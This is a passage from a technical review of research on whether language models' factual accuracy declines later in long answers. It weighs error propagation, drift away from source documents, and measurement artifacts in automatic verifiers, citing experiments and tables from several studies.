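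Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment can't distinguish between. Replacing the original error with anything else may prevent later details that the model had based on it. Alternatively, some of the later errors may have been unrelated to the first and happened not to recur when the model continued from different words.

The second possibility is hard to dismiss because of how the researchers selected the answers. Suppose a model adds a false detail to half of its answers on obscure subjects, whatever fact comes first. If researchers keep only the answers with a false detail, the original error rate will be close to 100%, and about half of the rewritten answers will contain one. The actual results were roughly the same, so the error rate could have halved even if early errors don't cause later ones. Rewording the original error without correcting it would have shown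 how much rewriting alone reduces later errors.

### Guidance from a stronger model

Chakrabarti tried to interrupt chains of errors while the model was writing, using a larger model from the same family as a guide. Both models assign a probability to every possible next token *x*. The measure of their disagreement about a token is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{small}}(x) - \log p_{\text{large}}(x)$$

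The method intervenes when the larger model favours a token to which the smaller model gives unusually low probability. For the next couple of tokens, it makes the smaller model less likely to choose words on which the disagreement is far above or below its average, while keeping that average the same. The smaller model then continues until the next intervention. A Claude model checks the claims.

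This reduced the share of later claims that were unsupported by between 35% and 74% across six models. The reduction was smallest for OLMo-3-7B, from 60.6% to 39.4%, and largest for Llama-3.2-3B, from 45.7% to 11.9%. Answer length barely changed. When the method instead increased the spread of disagreement in the Qwen and OLMo models, errors did not fall, so disturbing the text was not enough to reduce them.

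The experiment shows that a larger model can steer a smaller one away from errors, but not that earlier errors caused later ones. In answers of about 256 tokens, the method intervened at an average of 16 to 48 tokens, so it could have prevented many errors individually, even if none caused another. Keeping the average disagreement fixed does not remove the larger model's influence, because that model's probabilities still determine which words become less likely.

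The reported reduction is also optimistic. Chakrabarti tried several settings and reported the one that worked best for each model, and the Qwen and OLMo tests used only 20 to 23 answers per model. Chakrabarti describes the result as a ceiling for this kind of method, not something a user could expect from it.

A narrower version of the experiment comes closer to testing propagation. It changed only the words between two consecutive false claims, leaving the first error in place, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors across the models and settings. But the researcher had selected only comparison answers that contained a second error, so some of those errors should disappear whenever a model writes the passage differently. In the LongFact++ answers described earlier, the claim that followed an error by Qwen3-8B was wrong only half the time. Preventing 33% to 39% of that model's second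 errors is therefore not clearly better than having it write the passage again.

### Why the results differ

The experiments introduced errors in different ways, tested models with different amounts of knowledge, and scored different parts of the text:

| Test | Source of the early error | What the model knew | Later text scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The model | Enough to reject most of its false claims | The defence of a yes/no answer |
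| Zhao and colleagues, altered sentence | The researchers | Enough to get about 91% of later claims right | The rest of a long biography |
| Chakrabarti, next claim | The model | Much more in larger models than in smaller ones | One claim |
| Amit and colleagues, edited letters | The model and the researchers | A simple rule for translating each letter | One letter, at varying distances |
| Sadi and colleagues | The model | Almost none of the facts asked for | The rest of a short answer |

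When a model makes an error by itself, it often lacks information about the subject. If GPT-4o gets a minor actor's birthplace wrong, it probably has little information about the actor's childhood either, so more errors are likely to follow. Studies of these natural errors can therefore overstate how much early errors cause later ones. Studies that insert errors can understate the effect, because the model may have enough information to continue correctly. For example, when researchers insert a false birth date for Harrison Ford, GPT-4o can still name his films correctly.

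How well known the subject is also matters because error propagation in its strongest form requires the model to have a correct fact that the earlier error stops it from using. In the test by Sadi and colleagues, the models almost never had such a fact. The researchers note that their choice of questions made this form of propagation particularly hard to find.

The results also depend on how closely the later text is tied to the error. If someone never worked for an orchestra, any claim about their years there is false too, but a claim about their marriage could still be true. A defense of a wrong answer about a prime number depends entirely on that answer, while most claims in a biography are only loosely connected. This would explain why one false claim can lead directly to another, even though the correlation in GPT-4o's biographies disappears after a single claim.

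Another experiment by Sadi and colleagues fits this account. They placed a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among unrelated true ones, then asked Pythia-2.8B, a small model without chat training, about that fact. It repeated the false answer in 650 of 666 tests, often on facts it otherwise knew, although the prompt included examples that told it to answer from the text. A false claim can easily override what a model knows about the same fact, but this result is no reason to expect errors about other facts.

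Early errors could cause later ones even in the DNA exercise, where the right translation of each letter doesn't depend on the others. The model has to keep its place in a long, repetitive sequence, and wrong letters in its own output could make that harder or suggest a different translation rule. Neither problem has a close equivalent in a biography, where the next fact doesn't depend on counting the ones before it. The SALT results are therefore stronger evidence about long calculations and copying than about recalled facts.

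### The experiment that would decide

An experiment that could settle the question would use the models' own errors, compare each correction with other edits in the same place, and follow the effects through a long answer:

1. A model writes long answers about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. In separate sessions, the researchers ask it short questions to find out which facts it knows.
2. At the first error in each answer, they make four versions of the text. One keeps the error, one rewords it, one replaces it with the truth, and one replaces it with a different falsehood.
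3. The model writes several continuations of every version, including the unchanged one, so that a fresh attempt doesn't look like a benefit of the correction.
4. People who don't know which version they are reading check the later claims. They score claims that depend on the edited fact separately from claims that could be true either way.

If errors spread generally, the true version should lead to fewer errors than the reworded or newly false ones, even in claims that don't depend on the edited fact. The benefit should be greatest where the model knows the later facts. If only the dependent claims improve, errors do spread, but only to claims that depend on them. If the true version does no better than a reworded error, the halving that Sadi and colleagues found probably came from rewriting the answers. They propose repeating their test with questions that each model answers correctly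 on its own, which would cover part of this design.

Correcting only the first error would not explain why accuracy falls later in an answer, because the model could make new errors afterwards. In a second set of answers, the researchers should therefore correct every false claim as soon as the model writes it, and compare the accuracy of new claims at each position with that in uncorrected answers. If accuracy still fell just as steeply, earlier errors could not be the cause of the decline.

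## The view that models drift away from their sources

When a model writes a biography from memory, an error can come from missing knowledge or from poor writing. Summaries help to separate these causes because the model is given the facts in the source document. Missing knowledge alone therefore can't explain errors that become more common towards the end of the summary.

Studies of summaries measure faithfulness, which is agreement with the documents given to the model, rather than factual accuracy. If a document gives the wrong year for a flood, a faithful summary repeats the error, and a summary that corrects it is accurate but unfaithful.

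One explanation for a decline in faithfulness is that a model relies less on the source document and more on its own text as its answer grows. Each time the model generates a token, its attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with higher weights have more influence on the result. The weights add up to a fixed total, so more weight on the model's own unfinished answer leaves less for the document.

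A model starts a summary with only the document and the instructions to work from, but by the end it also has several hundred words of its own on the same subject. If it bases new sentences on its own paraphrase, it can lose a qualification or add a detail that the document doesn't support.

### Summaries scored in five parts

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Llama also summarised scientific papers, medical papers and government reports. For each document, they asked for a short summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one of up to about 30% of the document's length. They excluded summaries that repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, a common fault in the long ones.

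They scored the summaries as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 8B splits each sentence into atomic claims, and a filter removes unnecessary ones.
2. A second model compares each claim separately with every part of the source and estimates how strongly that part supports it, from 0 to 1.
3. The claim keeps its highest score.
4. The researchers divide the summary into five equal parts and average the scores in each.

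A score of 0.76 is an average degree of support, not the share of claims that the source supports. On a different measure, in which GPT-4 checked each sentence against the source, Llama's long Wikipedia summaries scored between 79% and 87%.

These are the scores for long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles:

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
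| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The table follows the paper's appendix, which conflicts with its main text. The fall from 0.76 to 0.61 is listed as Llama's in the main text, but the appendix lists the same row of scores under GPT-4o mini. The appendix is probably right, because in a separate experiment by the same researchers, Llama's scores stayed level for the first four-fifths of the summary and then dropped. That pattern is closer to Llama's row in the appendix than to the gradual fall in the disputed row.

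Single rows are noisy, so it helps to average over all eight document lengths. The researchers measure the final drop by subtracting the score of the last fifth from the average of the first four. In hundredths of a point on the 0-to-1 scale, the average drops are:

| Model | Short summaries | Long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
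| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

Three of the four models clearly became less faithful at the end of their long summaries, while Mistral showed almost no decline on average. On this measure, only Llama and Qwen had a larger drop in long summaries than in short ones, although Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is more severe in long summaries. GPT-4o mini's drop was slightly smaller in its long summaries, and Mistral's was much smaller. The drop does not require a long document. In GPT-4o mini's short summaries, it was about 0.09 for 1,000-token articles and 0.10 for 8,000-token ones.

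Faithfulness also dropped at the end of Llama's long summaries of the other three kinds of document, by an average of 0.05 to 0.08. But the opening was seldom the most faithful part. The second fifth of the summary scored higher than the first in 20 of the 24 combinations of document type and length.

Llama's summaries often improved after the opening and became less faithful only near the end. In GPT-4o's biographies, by contrast, the first sentence was the most accurate, and most of the fall came directly after it. The two declines may therefore have different causes, and a reader of the summaries would have more reason to distrust the last paragraph than to trust the first.

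Running out of material is unlikely to explain why accuracy falls over the course of a summary. The researchers requested summaries of 1,400 to 1,750 words for 7,000-token articles, but the models wrote only 751 to 925 words on average. An article of that length contains far more than 900 words' worth of facts, and models that stop so far below the target are not adding sentences to reach it. They could still run out of points they had selected as important.

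### Summaries by people

Yang and colleagues tested whether summaries become less faithful towards the end, whoever writes them, because the main points usually come first. They compared Llama's summaries of news stories with human ones, using the same scoring procedure. Llama's score fell below 0.6 in the final part, while the human score dipped around the middle and recovered towards the end. Neither the usual order of a summary nor the scoring procedure therefore inevitably produces a final drop.

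The comparison covers one model and one collection of news stories, with documents of about 2,000 tokens. People and models may also end their summaries differently. A closing sentence such as "Overall, the town has a rich and varied history" draws on a whole article, and perhaps no single passage supports it. The scoring procedure compares each claim with one part of the source at a time, so it could give this sentence a low score even if the article justifies it. If models write such endings more often than journalists do, some of Llama's final drop could come from vague conclusions rather than false details. Checking the low-scoring claims by hand would show how many are wrong.

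### Evidence about attention

Earlier work on models that describe images had found that attention shifts from the image to the model's own words as a description grows. Yang and colleagues looked for a similar shift in summaries. They divided the source and the summary into blocks of 100 tokens, then calculated the average attention weight between each block and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary.

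In Llama, the last sentence had nearly four times the weight of the other two, while in Mistral all three had similar weights. The researchers also report that in most models, though not in Mistral, attention became more concentrated on generated text as the output grew. They interpret these results as evidence that attention to the model's own text is associated with unfaithful claims.

This is a correlation, and comparing Llama with Mistral can't establish a cause, because the two models also differ in their training and design. Some shift in attention is also unavoidable, because a model has almost no text of its own to attend to when it writes its first sentence, and hundreds of words by the last. The view also has trouble explaining why Mistral's short summaries became less faithful at the end, by nearly 0.05. If Mistral's even attention prevents this decline in long summaries, something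 else must happen in short ones.

A stronger test would change only a model's attention to the source at the end of a summary. If a drop in attention causes the decline in faithfulness, reversing the drop should make the last sentences more faithful.

### Four attempted remedies

The researchers tried four existing methods on 7,000-token Wikipedia articles, using Llama 3.1 8B or a version of it:

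- **Summarising in chunks.** The BooookScore method divides the document into pieces of about 2,000 tokens, has the model summarise each one, and merges the results in stages.
- **Sparse attention.** MInference calculates only some of the attention weights, which makes long documents faster to process.
- **Training on long outputs.** LongWriter is a version of Llama with additional training on very long texts.
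- **Favouring the source.** AdaCAD adjusts the choice of each token to give more influence to the document and less to what the model learned in training.

| Method | Average of first four fifths | Last fifth | Drop, in hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without a remedy | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarising in chunks | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Sparse attention | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| Training on long outputs | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
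| Favouring the source | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Chunking nearly removed the drop. This fits the attention explanation, since each partial summary is short and the model stays close to the small piece of source it is summarizing. But merging could also spread errors through the summary. If each partial summary is slightly less faithful at its end, merging would scatter those endings, and the final paragraph would no longer stand out. This can't be the whole effect, because the average score over the whole summary also rose, from about 0.72 to 0.77.

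AdaCAD increased the drop to 15.8 because the first four-fifths of the summaries became more faithful while the last fifth stayed at 0.64. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models drift away from their sources, since a method that strengthens the document's influence should help most where that influence has weakened. The adjustment may be too small by the end of a long summary. Or the unfaithful claims at the end may come from the model's own earlier sentences, whereas AdaCAD is designed to settle conflicts between the document and the model's trained knowledge.

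LongWriter's result is also evidence that length alone doesn't explain the decline. Its long summaries averaged 3,291 words, compared with 834 for ordinary Llama, yet their last fifth scored higher for faithfulness than Llama's. The fourth fifth scored only 0.63, so the decline hadn't disappeared. Each of these results comes from one model, one type of document and one document length.

### Why preceding text did not harm recalled facts

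If a growing answer makes a model less accurate in general, the same thing should happen when it writes from memory. In the two-section biographies described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that a longer account of a person's early life barely affected the career section after it. The result was similar when the first section covered the person's personal life instead:

| Topic of the first section | Length of the first section | Precision of the career section |
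|---|---|---|
| Early life | 100 words | 92.50% |
| Early life | About 400 words | 92.26% |
| Personal life | About 150 words | 92.49% |
| Personal life | About 450 words | 92.79% |

Over three runs, 300 additional words lowered precision slightly in one case and raised it slightly in the other, so there is no sign that the preceding text reduced accuracy.

The experiment doesn't contradict the results for summaries, because GPT-4o had no document to drift away from. To recall a fact about a well-known actor, a model mainly needs to keep track of the name and the topic. Both are easy to find in 400 words of biography, and the model learned the fact itself in training. In a summary, the model has to find the right passage among thousands of tokens for every new claim, and it can easily follow its own earlier sentences instead, which mention the same people, dates and places. SALT's calculation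 and copying exercises, in which accuracy fell with length even after correct output, are more like summarizing than writing a biography is.

The biographies also changed topic just before the scored section. A new heading could give the model a fresh start, with easy facts about the person's career still unused. Most summaries have no such break. The test stopped at about 450 words of preceding text, whereas the long summaries averaged 750 words or more and followed 7,000-token articles. A direct comparison would add a source document to the two-section design, vary the length of the first section, and score the faithfulness of a fixed final section.

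### Biographies with supplied passages

A biography written with the help of retrieved documents falls between these two cases. In their retrieval experiment, Tu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens about each person. Both models made far fewer unsupported claims with the passages, but they still made more of them in the later parts of the biography.

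The models seem to have used the passages. When Gemini judged its own claims, it accepted fewer of the true ones than it had without retrieval. The researchers suggest that the rejected true claims came from passages containing facts the model hadn't learned in training, so it labeled them as errors.

The later rise in unsupported claims fits the idea of drift but is not strong evidence for it. Tu and colleagues attribute the rise to error propagation and did not test that explanation against drift or gaps in the passages. The rise is also in the number of unsupported claims, not their share. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to check whether the passages contained the correct fact each time the model made a late error. This would distinguish failures to use the source from errors made because the source lacked the fact.

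### Less to see, earlier errors

Researchers can also vary the amount of evidence by using models that describe images. An unfaithful claim by these models is usually an object that isn't in the picture. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested three older models, LLaVA 1.5 7B, Qwen VL Chat and MiniGPT-4, on 500 photographs. They recorded where each object appeared as a fraction of the description's length, and confirmed that invented objects were more common later on.

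The researchers then gave the models less to describe. In one test, they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another, they put two sentences about the photograph into the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier in the descriptions, and adding more sentences to the prompt made them appear earlier still.

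The cropping result is more informative than the result from adding sentences, because cropping removes visual evidence without adding text. If errors depended only on the number of words already written, cropping would make no difference. The model seems to describe what it can recognise and then invent objects to complete the description, which resembles facts exhaustion with visible objects in place of remembered facts. The effect of adding sentences is harder to interpret, because the extra text leaves the model with fewer new things to describe but also competes with the image for its attention.

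When the researchers gave the models five different prompts for each image, the models often invented the same objects. On average, about 30% of the invented objects appeared in only one of the five descriptions. Random errors that accumulated would repeat less often. The models more likely associate certain objects with a scene, such as a fork with a dinner table, and mention them after covering the real ones.

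Still, these results show where invented objects appear, but not what share of the objects at each position are invented. An earlier average position could mean more errors at the start, fewer at the end, or both. The three models are also much weaker than current ones, and recognising objects is a narrower task than summarising an argument.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's attention tended to focus on the relevant part of the image when the model named a real object, but was more scattered when it invented one. The scattered patterns resembled one another. This finding links unfaithful claims to attention more directly than the measurements on summaries do, because it compares correct and incorrect words within the same description. It remains unclear whether scattered attention causes the invention or occurs because there is nothing in the image to focus on.

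### Errors in research reports

Deep research systems, such as those from OpenAI and Google, plan a series of web searches, read the results, and write a report with citations. These reports can run to thousands of words, so drift would matter more in them than in a one-page summary.

Several studies have measured how often the reports contain errors. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, collected 100 reports from each of four systems and had a language model compare every claim with the source it cited:

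| System | Average length in tokens | Claims with full support from the cited source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 71% |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 69% |
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 56% |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 55% |

A claim with several citations counts once for each citation. The claims without full support include partly supported ones, so they aren't all errors. Perplexity's reports were about a seventh as long as Gemini's and had almost the same rate of full support. A shorter report from a different product is therefore not necessarily more faithful, but this doesn't show that length is harmless, because the systems differ in many other ways.

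A claim can match its citation and still be false, so in *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked both cited and uncited statements against the wider web. They used 900 reports from nine commercial systems. An agent called Manus had the highest share of correct statements, at 82.3%. The remaining 17.7% is not an error rate, because statements that the checker could neither confirm nor refute also counted against a system.

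Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found in *DeepFact* (2026) that 27.0% of the test claims taken unaltered from research reports lacked support. They deliberately sampled important and risky claims, so the figure is probably higher than the average for a whole report. They also counted a whole sentence as unsupported if any part of it was doubtful.

The same study found that these reports are very hard to check. The researchers recruited doctoral-level specialists to judge claims in their own fields and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Automatic checkers designed for simpler facts also did badly. SAFE agreed with the final labels 55.9% of the time and recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims. If SAFE were used to plot accuracy by position, the curve would therefore largely reflect which true claims SAFE failed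 to confirm.

### Early in the research, or early in the report

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined the work a research system does before it writes its report. They divided each run into rounds of planning, searching and summarising, and checked the claims and plans at every step. Their 100 queries were deliberately difficult. They chose 75 because two other research systems had made many errors on them, and altered the other 25 so that no correct answer existed.

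The researchers split each run into three equal stages and traced later errors back to earlier ones. They counted an error as a source if a later false claim followed from it or a later step relied on it. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of source errors occurred in the first stage. An open system from Salesforce had fewer early source errors, and more than 40% of its errors occurred in the last stage.

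The figure of 57% sounds like evidence that the first stage is especially prone to error, but an early error also has more time to affect something else. Suppose errors arise evenly throughout a run, and the chance that an error affects a later step is proportional to how much of the run remains. The share of source errors in the first third would then be

$$1 - \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{5}{9} \approx 56\%$$

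The reported share is therefore close to what would occur if early steps were no more error-prone than late ones. The study also found that, in the five systems whose plans the researchers could see, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps built on earlier false claims. Early errors may still be worth correcting first, because they have the most chances to spread.

The systems also made less use of passages from later searches, even when those passages were more relevant to the question. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the systems settle on their first findings and neglect better evidence they find later. This would be a form of drift over the whole run, in which the model gives its existing conclusions more weight than new sources. A milder explanation is that later searches often confirm what the system has already found, so it has less reason to use their results.

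None of this shows where errors appear in the finished report. A system might misread a company's accounts in its first search and put the false figure in the report's conclusion, or discover something in its last search and put it in the opening summary. The study treats the whole report as the final summary of the run, so the report's first and last paragraphs both come at the end of the research. If a system wrote up its findings in the order it made them, errors concentrated early in the research would make the opening of the report less accurate, the opposite of the usual position effect.

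The accuracy figures for research reports above are averages over whole reports or samples of claims, and none compares early paragraphs with late ones. The claim that such reports become less accurate towards the end therefore rests on the experiments with summaries. Those experiments used small models and documents of at most 8,000 tokens, while a research system combines many web pages and may write each section separately, as the chunking method does. The checking procedure in *DeepResearchEval* already splits every report into segments before extracting statements, so its verdicts could be grouped by position without checking the reports again.

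## The view that measurement exaggerates the decline

A verifier that makes more mistakes on the kind of claim that comes late in an answer will show a decline even when the model's accuracy never changes. The way researchers average and weight claims can have the same effect. Sceptics can also point to a large test that showed no decline.

In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) studied how well models judge claims without looking anything up. To get claims to test, they had Llama 3.1 8B answer the 7,917 prompts in WildHallucinations, split the answers into 46,605 atomic claims, and had the larger Llama 3.1 70B check each claim against the evidence supplied with the collection. They then plotted the share of false claims by relative position in the answer, separately for short answers (up to six claims) and medium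 ones (seven to twelve). They saw no systematic rise in errors towards the end in either group.

Chakrabarti tested the same model on the same collection and found that the share of unsupported claims rose from 45% to 87%. Chakrabarti used only 48 subjects, all of moderate difficulty, so the two results are compatible if accuracy falls steeply for some subjects and stays level for most.

The null result is weak evidence about long answers because the answers tested contained only about six claims on average, roughly a tenth as many as GPT-4o's biographies. Too few answers had twelve or more claims for a reliable comparison at any position. The significance tests also compared methods of detecting errors and did not test whether the error rate rose.

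The result may also have been affected by a filter, in which another model removed about a fifth of the claims because they were vague or unclear out of context. In an answer about the musician Moby, it removed "He rose to international fame" and also the statement that the album *Play* came out in 1999, which doesn't name the artist. Later claims often rely on earlier sentences for their subject, so the filter may have removed more of them. This would have hidden a real decline in accuracy if many of those claims were false, or prevented an apparent decline if they were true but hard to check.

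### True claims that the source omits

A verifier that checks claims against only one Wikipedia page may reject more true claims late in a biography than early on. An actor's page nearly always gives their nationality and profession, which tend to come first in a biography, but it may not name the director of a film in which they had a small part.

Suppose 95% of a model's claims are true throughout an answer, and the verifier never accepts a false one. If it wrongly rejects 3% of the true claims early in the answer and 12% late in the answer, measured accuracy would fall from about 92% to 84% even though actual accuracy stayed the same.

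| | Early claims | Late claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are true | 95% | 95% |
| True claims that the verifier rejects | 3% | 12% |
| Measured precision | 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 92% | 0.95 × 0.88 ≈ 84% |

The measured decline of eight points is larger than the one in GPT-4o's biographies, although the model's accuracy hasn't changed at all.

Real verifiers do make enough mistakes for this to be possible. When Zhao and colleagues compared three automatic procedures with human judges, who could search the whole internet, the procedures matched the majority verdict on 786 claims at these rates:

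| Procedure | Evidence | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% |
| SAFE | Google Search | 84.48% |
| BAFE | A Wikipedia page, then Google Search | 89.31% |

FActScore disagreed with people on 236 of the 786 claims, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to its narrow evidence. Its close match with human averages in its original tests is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because the human fact-checkers also relied on Wikipedia and would have shared many of its gaps.

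The agreement rates show that one-page checking is unreliable enough to distort a curve of accuracy by position, but not how much it did, because the rates combine true claims that a procedure rejected with false claims that it accepted, and early claims with late ones.

Human fact-checkers who rely on Wikipedia can also mark true claims as unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that fact-checkers had labelled unsupported. Only 13 conflicted with a specific sentence in Wikipedia. The researchers inferred that another seven were wrong because the relevant page didn't mention them. One of these was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which could easily be true even if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Three more were labelling mistakes, typically because the information was on another Wikipedia page but not the person's own. The page on the newspaper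 *Românul*, for example, lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but Arbore's page doesn't mention this.

Outside biographies, one reference document may cover even less. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) checked descriptions of books and films against a plot summary and assumed the summary contained all the relevant information. Before any further training, Mistral 7B scored 13.6%. A summary leaves out most scenes, so an accurate account of a minor scene would count as an error, and the score can't show how often this happened.

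A verifier can reduce the problem by labeling each claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled. Santillana had Formula 1 timing data that gave a complete list of the relevant facts, and separated claims that the data contradicted from claims that it could not settle. If researchers plotted only contradicted claims by their position in the answer, missing evidence could no longer create a false rise in errors, though it could still hide a real one.

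The distinction between unsupported and contradicted claims matters less for biographies than for other subjects. Jafari and colleagues found that, across several kinds of question, more errors were unsupported claims than contradicted ones. They suggest, however, that errors in biographies are often direct contradictions, such as a wrong birth year. Most of the evidence on how accuracy changes with position in an answer comes from biographies, so the errors in it may be more genuine than the general pattern implies.

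### Irrelevant claims and repeated penalties

Because FActScore counts irrelevant claims as failures, recalculating the human-labelled scores without them raises all three, and PerplexityAI's most:

| System | Supported | Unsupported | Irrelevant | Score as published | Score without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
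| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

The first three columns of figures leave out abstentions, so they don't add up to 100%. For PerplexityAI, the calculation is 64.9 / (64.9 + 11.1), or 85.4%.

Irrelevant claims can make a position curve fall even when the share of relevant claims that are false stays level. Suppose the first half of a biography contains 16 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, while the second half contains 12 supported, 3 unsupported and 5 irrelevant. FActScore falls from 80% to 60%, but precision among the relevant claims is 80% in both halves.

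Some irrelevant claims also necessarily come after the mistakes they depend on. The irrelevant claims that InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote usually elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim, like the remark in Ylona Garcia's biography that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show. FActScore penalises both claims, so the elaboration adds a second penalty slightly later in the text.

This objection could explain much of PerplexityAI's decline but not all of ChatGPT's, because unsupported claims also became more common in ChatGPT's answers. It also does not apply to Zhao and colleagues' results, since BAFE has no "irrelevant" label. BAFE would count the statement that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show as true, so true remarks about a film would raise the score of that part of a biography even if they followed a false film credit.

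### Errors that the verifier accepts

Measurement can also make late text look more accurate than it is. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography, written by Llama 2 13B, that combines different men named Dick Hanley into one. It gives the birth year of a swimmer, 1936, and the death year of an American football figure, 1970. The biography still gets a FActScore of 100% because each claim is true of some Dick Hanley.

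To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave the models five Wikipedia passages per name and asked for a biography. Annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models with both the usual FActScore and D-FActScore. For D-FActScore, they decided how many different people a reader would think the text described, matched each of them to one Wikipedia page, and checked the claims about that person against that page alone.

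| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama's error rate rose from 5.2% to 21.6%, and Llama fell behind Tulu. The names were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary biographies should contain far fewer of these errors.

One of Chiang and Lee's examples shows how such mistakes could hide a decline, though they did not plot the errors by position. A biography of John Hemming begins with the British explorer of that name. It later attributes to him the grammar school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. FActScore is 100% throughout, while D-FActScore is 71%. The misattributed facts all come after the opening.

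Min and colleagues' automatic verifier reads only the subject's own page, which partly protects it from accepting facts about the wrong person. Searching the web is the usual remedy for missing evidence, and it lets a verifier recognise more true claims. But the verifier may then also accept a fact about someone else, which makes errors of identity harder to detect.

### Averages, closing remarks and weights

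Combining short and long answers in one curve can create a small decline. Suppose half of a model's answers have six sentences and are 50% accurate throughout, while the other half have twelve sentences and are 90% accurate throughout. With Tu and colleagues' grouping, the short answers each supply one sentence to the first fifth and two to the last, and the long ones two and three. The averages are

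$$\frac{1 \times 50 + 2 \times 90}{3} \approx 76.7\%, \qquad \frac{2 \times 50 + 3 \times 90}{5} = 74\%$$

so the curve falls by nearly three points although no answer becomes less accurate. If the researchers had grouped sentences by number instead, the curve would have risen from 70% to 90%, because only the long answers reach a seventh sentence. Vazhentsev and colleagues reduced this problem by plotting short and medium answers separately. Chakrabarti's fitted curve gives every answer its own general level of difficulty, and it still shows a decline in most cases.

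Closing remarks are another possible source of bias. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru ends by praising his "commitment to justice and legal reform". No document is likely to prove or disprove this, yet BAFE treats every statement as checkable. Five of the 30 PerplexityAI claims that Min and colleagues examined were similarly subjective. A single vague remark at the end of a six-sentence biography makes up half of its last fifth. The bias could go either way, because a strict verifier would reject such remarks and a lenient one would accept them.

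Equal weighting is a separate issue, because a wrong profession misleads a reader more than a wrong date for a minor role, but each counts as one error. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) includes a test of answers whose central claims the researchers had falsified. Precision, calculated over all the claims up to each point, started low and rose as correct details diluted the central error. A long answer can therefore score well overall even if its main point is wrong.

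Suppose one in ten claims is wrong in an answer's opening and three in ten are wrong in its ending. If every claim counts equally, the opening scores 90% and the ending 70%. If the opening's wrong claim is the central one and counts five times as much as each of the others, the opening scores 9 out of 14, or 64%, which is lower than the ending. But models usually get central facts right. GPT-4o's first sentences were 97% accurate, so weighting claims by importance would seldom reverse the comparison for that model. It would still raise the average score of many long answers, because their mistakes tend to concern minor details.

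### How much the objections can explain

Accuracy also falls in tasks that need no search for evidence, such as the exercises with one right output that Amit and colleagues used. *LongProc* (2025), a test of long step-by-step procedures, offers similar evidence. If a model gets each entry right with the same independent probability *p*, it gets all *n* right with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. A model that is 99% accurate per entry would complete 50 entries without error 61% of the time and 100 entries 37% of the time. The researchers used results at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to predict performance on longer outputs. Performance was generally worse than predicted, which implies that errors per entry increased, though Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception on two tasks. Longer procedures might also be harder from the start, so this is weaker evidence of a decline within each output.

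These exercises show that accuracy can fall without any gap in the evidence, but they don't involve recalling facts about the world. For factual answers, one can calculate how bad a verifier would have to be to create the whole decline. Suppose the true error rate never changes and the verifier makes no mistakes at the start. If *e*<sub>1</sub> is the measured error rate at the start and *e*<sub>2</sub> the rate later, then

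$$\text{true later claims rejected} = \frac{e_2 - e_1}{1 - e_1}, \qquad \text{later rejections that are wrong} = \frac{e_2 - e_1}{e_2}$$

| Answers | Measured errors, start → later | True later claims rejected | Later rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, biographies | 2.9% → 9.2% | 6.5% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, LongFact++ | 11.1% → 28% | 19% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B, biographies | 13.8% → 45% | 36% | 69% |
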